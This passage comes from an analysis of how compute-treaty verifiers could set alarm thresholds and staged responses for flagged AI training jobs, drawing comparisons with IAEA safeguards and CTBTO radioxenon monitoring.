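How much a false alarm harms the prover depends on the response. If each alarm stopped a job on 64 accelerators for a day, 306 alarms would lose as much computing as turning off about 650 accelerators for a month. A training run can resume from its last saved copy, but users of an interrupted public service lose access immediately. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI systems may support critical services or create substantial economic value, so shutting them down could be very costly.

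False alarms may do more harm by exposing secrets than by wasting computing time, since Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of AI code to that of the location of nuclear weapons. At 306 false alarms a month, inspectors would have grounds to ask about nearly 3,700 permitted jobs a year. A prover might suspect that the verifier had set the alarm threshold low to gain access, which is a reason to fix the threshold in the agreement. The burden would also be uneven if errors recurred. An owner whose unusual program was flagged every month would have to choose between repeated scrutiny and giving up permitted work.

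Missing a banned run could be worse than all of this. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy and hide, so discovering the run afterward may not undo it. If the other parties learned of a missed run from a spy or a leak, they might also stop trusting the monitoring and resume their own training. But the harm from a miss grows with the size of the run. A run slightly above 10^24 operations uses less computing than DeepSeek-V3 did, so it is hard to justify giving it the same M as a run a thousand times larger.

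### Responses in stages

Since different responses justify different thresholds, the verifier can begin with the less burdensome ones and use the more burdensome ones only for jobs that remain unexplained. The table continues the example in which the classifier always flags 1 percent of permitted jobs. Its first two rows follow from the earlier rates. The other rows assume that a query clears 90 percent of the remaining permitted jobs, that more telemetry clears 80 percent of the rest, and that a violator has a 5 percent chance of passing each of these two stages.

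| Completed stage | Permitted jobs still in question | Chance that the violation is still in question |
|---|---|---|
| First flagged window | 306 | 99% |
| An hour of further windows | 100 | 99% |
| Query to the prover | 10 | 94% |
| More telemetry | 2 | 89% |

About one in three of the inspections that follow would find a violation, compared with one in 310 if inspectors responded to every first alarm. But each stage that clears compliant jobs can also clear a violating one by mistake, and together the stages lower the detection rate from 99 to 89 percent.

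In this example the extra telemetry is worthwhile. After the query, each remaining job has nearly a 9 percent chance of being the violation, which exceeds the 4.8 percent needed for an inspection. Inspecting all ten innocent jobs would cost 500 units. Collecting more telemetry first reduces this to 100 units, but adds the cost of the telemetry and about 47 units of expected harm from clearing the violation by mistake.

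The verifier can use software to send a routine query asking what a group of accelerators was doing at a particular time. The prover answers with a declaration specific enough to compare with the traffic. If the same program caused an earlier alarm and the verifier has recorded its normal traffic, software could resolve the new alarm without human review. Additional telemetry could include measurements at finer time resolution, storage records or power readings. The new measurement should be of a different kind from the first, because repeating the first would repeat its systematic errors.

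The next step is a rerun of some declared work or a brief look at the code, if the two sides can agree on either. On-site inspectors can also use evidence unrelated to classification. Baker and colleagues note that security cameras, already standard in data centers, could show whether anyone has moved or tampered with chips, and that inspectors could compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms. A halt should be the last step, unless the run is close to the limit and the evidence is already strong.

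The stages also have to finish before a prohibited run does. A run on 1,024 H100s can reach the draft treaty's ceiling in about nine and a half days. If the hour of monitoring begins on the first day, the prover has a day to answer, and the additional telemetry takes two more, inspectors can arrive before the run is half finished. If the prover may take two weeks to answer, the verifier will usually learn of a violation only after it has succeeded. The treaty would need a deadline for each stage, and missing one could trigger the next stage.

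If inspectors come only after alarms, every visit looks like an accusation. Adding random visits makes each visit less embarrassing for the prover and lets the verifier check some jobs that raised no alarm.

### How nuclear inspectors set their alarms

Governments have accepted this kind of monitoring for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power plants and fuel factories to weapons. Inspectors compare the amount of material a plant should have, according to its records, with the amount actually there, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". At plants that handle powders and liquids, the difference is almost never zero because every measurement has some error, so the IAEA tests whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

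The IAEA's safeguards glossary recommends choosing the false-alarm probability before the test and keeping it small, "e.g. 1 %", to limit the number of false anomalies that inspectors have to investigate. It lists 20, 50 and 90 percent as common detection probabilities for deciding how many items to check. The IAEA thus plans some checks that would miss a violation four times out of five, but these can still be useful in combination. Twelve independent checks at 20 percent each would detect a continuing violation 93 percent of the time, and nine such checks, one on each day of a nine-day training run, would detect it 87 percent of the time.

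Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that an advisory group proposed these figures for detection and false alarms in 1977, after several years of work, and described them as provisional guidelines rather than requirements.

Reducing the false-alarm probability makes a test more likely to miss real violations, as in a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. Cochran describes a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year, of which about 1 percent, or 800 kilograms, is plutonium. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 percent, or 8 kilograms, when such a plant balances its plutonium accounts. This equals the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. To keep false alarms at 1 percent, the alarm threshold must be 2.33 standard errors, or about 19 kilograms. A loss of 8 kilograms would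 then cause an alarm only 9 percent of the time, and a detection probability of 90 percent would require a loss of about 29 kilograms. In a plant ten times as large, all the errors are ten times as large. Unexplained computing time poses the same problem in a data center, where a small percentage of a very large total can hide a violation.

The IAEA therefore doesn't rely on this test alone. It also uses seals, cameras and dust samples from surfaces, and it responds in stages. According to the glossary, an anomaly from a camera or seal does not necessarily mean that material is missing, and measuring the material determines whether it is. If dust samples don't match a country's declaration, the agency follows up with that country. If inspectors find a discrepancy in a sample of items, they can draw another sample.

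Inspections can also protect secrets. At some uranium enrichment plants, inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, under procedures meant to detect diversion without revealing sensitive technical information. A similar arrangement could let inspectors at AI data centers check cables and meters without seeing code or model weights.

Cochran's main criticism is that the IAEA's goal for detecting diverted plutonium metal was too slow. The agency estimates that a prepared country could turn the metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, but its detection goal was one month. He argues that even a month is too short for diplomacy to stop the conversion. He adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals required because resources were limited and member countries resisted. A banned training run can take about as long as that conversion, so the response has to be ready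 before an alarm is raised.

The IAEA's greatest failures involved secret material and activities at undeclared locations, and had little to do with alarm thresholds. According to the agency's glossary, the discovery of these secret programs led to reforms in the 1990s, including a 1997 model agreement that strengthened checks on whether declarations are complete. Even a perfect classifier in every declared data center would miss workloads in undeclared ones.

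### The test-ban monitors' xenon problem

Nuclear test monitors face a problem like that of a workload that always looks like training. Underground explosions can leak radioactive xenon, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that test the air for it. Factories that make radioactive isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment release the same gas. CTBTO's *Mitigating Effects of Xenon Emissions* (2015) explains that these emissions are harmless but can hide the trace of a real test or trigger the network's alarms. PNNL, a US national laboratory, reports that analysts can tell nuclear power plant emissions from those of explosions, but that isotope plants produce some of the same isotope ratios as a weapon.

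CTBTO analysts check in turn whether the detector found xenon, whether the amount is abnormal for that station compared with, say, the past year, and whether the ratios between isotopes fit an explosion or a civil facility. *Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening* (Liu, Kunkle and colleagues, 2024) sets out these checks as statistical tests. The second check is especially relevant to data centers because it gives each site its own baseline. A threshold with a 5 percent false-positive rate, the level that Liu and colleagues use for background ratios, would still flag about 18 samples a year at a station that takes one sample a day.

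Thresholds for detecting nuclear explosions involve a trade-off between missed explosions and false alarms. One warning sign is a ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 above 5. Liu and colleagues calculate that the ratio is about 8 on the first day after an explosion but only 1.3 on the second. The air may take several days to reach a monitoring station. They suggest lowering the threshold to 1 to catch explosions for longer. But at one American station, more than 5 percent of the measured ratios exceeded even the threshold of 5, and all of them came from civil sources. For another pair of isotopes, they suggest raising the threshold from 2 to 10. This reduces the share of readings above the threshold at that station to less than 5 percent, but it shortens the time during which an explosion would stand out.

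Combining two measurements can help. After North Korea's 2013 test, samples from Takasaki in Japan had a normal ratio between two of the isotopes, but their concentrations were outside the station's usual range. Similarly, a verifier could find that a job has ordinary traffic volume but unusual timing.

Isotope makers have also helped to solve the problem at its source. By the end of a 2015 workshop, ten producers had promised, in a pledge published by the CTBTO, to minimize their emissions as far as reasonably practicable and to provide information on request when analysts need to interpret a detection. World Nuclear News' *Isotope producers in atmospheric monitoring initiative* describes detectors that producers in Australia and Belgium have installed in their chimneys. If a station hundreds of kilometers away records xenon, analysts can check whether a plant released some at the right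 time. The operator of an unusual AI service could similarly keep a trusted log of its load, so that the verifier could match each suspicious burst to a known cause.

Research can also reduce a recurring error that taking more samples would not correct. Kalinowski (2025), in *New insights into isotopic activity ratios of discharges from nuclear facilities*, reports that, contrary to earlier simulations, isotope plants' releases do differ from the typical ratios after an explosion whenever xenon-131m is present. However, Bare, Mlwilo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating unusual high-level radioxenon detection episodes at several locations*, describe long periods when xenon was far above historical levels at Takasaki and at Wake Island in the Pacific. Some of these episodes included all four isotopes that the monitors look for, and analysts had to investigate their source.

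### Limits of the nuclear comparison

The same false-alarm rate can create very different amounts of work for inspectors. If a nuclear plant accounts for its material once a year and the IAEA applies one test with a 1 percent false-alarm probability, the plant can expect one false alarm a century. At the same rate, the hypothetical data center, with 10,000 permitted jobs a month, would have 100 false alarms a month. To match the plant, its classifier could wrongly flag only one in 12 million permitted jobs.

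The IAEA also knows its error rates better, because it can estimate them from physical standards and years of paired measurements by operators and inspectors. Nobody has a comparable history for AI workloads. A threshold based on xenon isotopes stays valid because the isotopes decay at fixed rates, but a threshold for AI workloads needs retesting as hardware and software change.

A slow investigation loses more evidence in a data center than in a nuclear plant. Nuclear material leaves traces, such as dust on surfaces, that inspectors can find long after the event, but an accelerator that trained a banned model last month may look exactly like one that served customers, unless someone kept records.

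Cooperation is also easier for isotope makers than it would be for AI developers. Xenon is a waste product, and the head of an Indonesian producer said that three years of work on reducing emissions had not been very expensive. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be sharing a detailed log of what its accelerators do and when, which could reveal its research plans to a rival.
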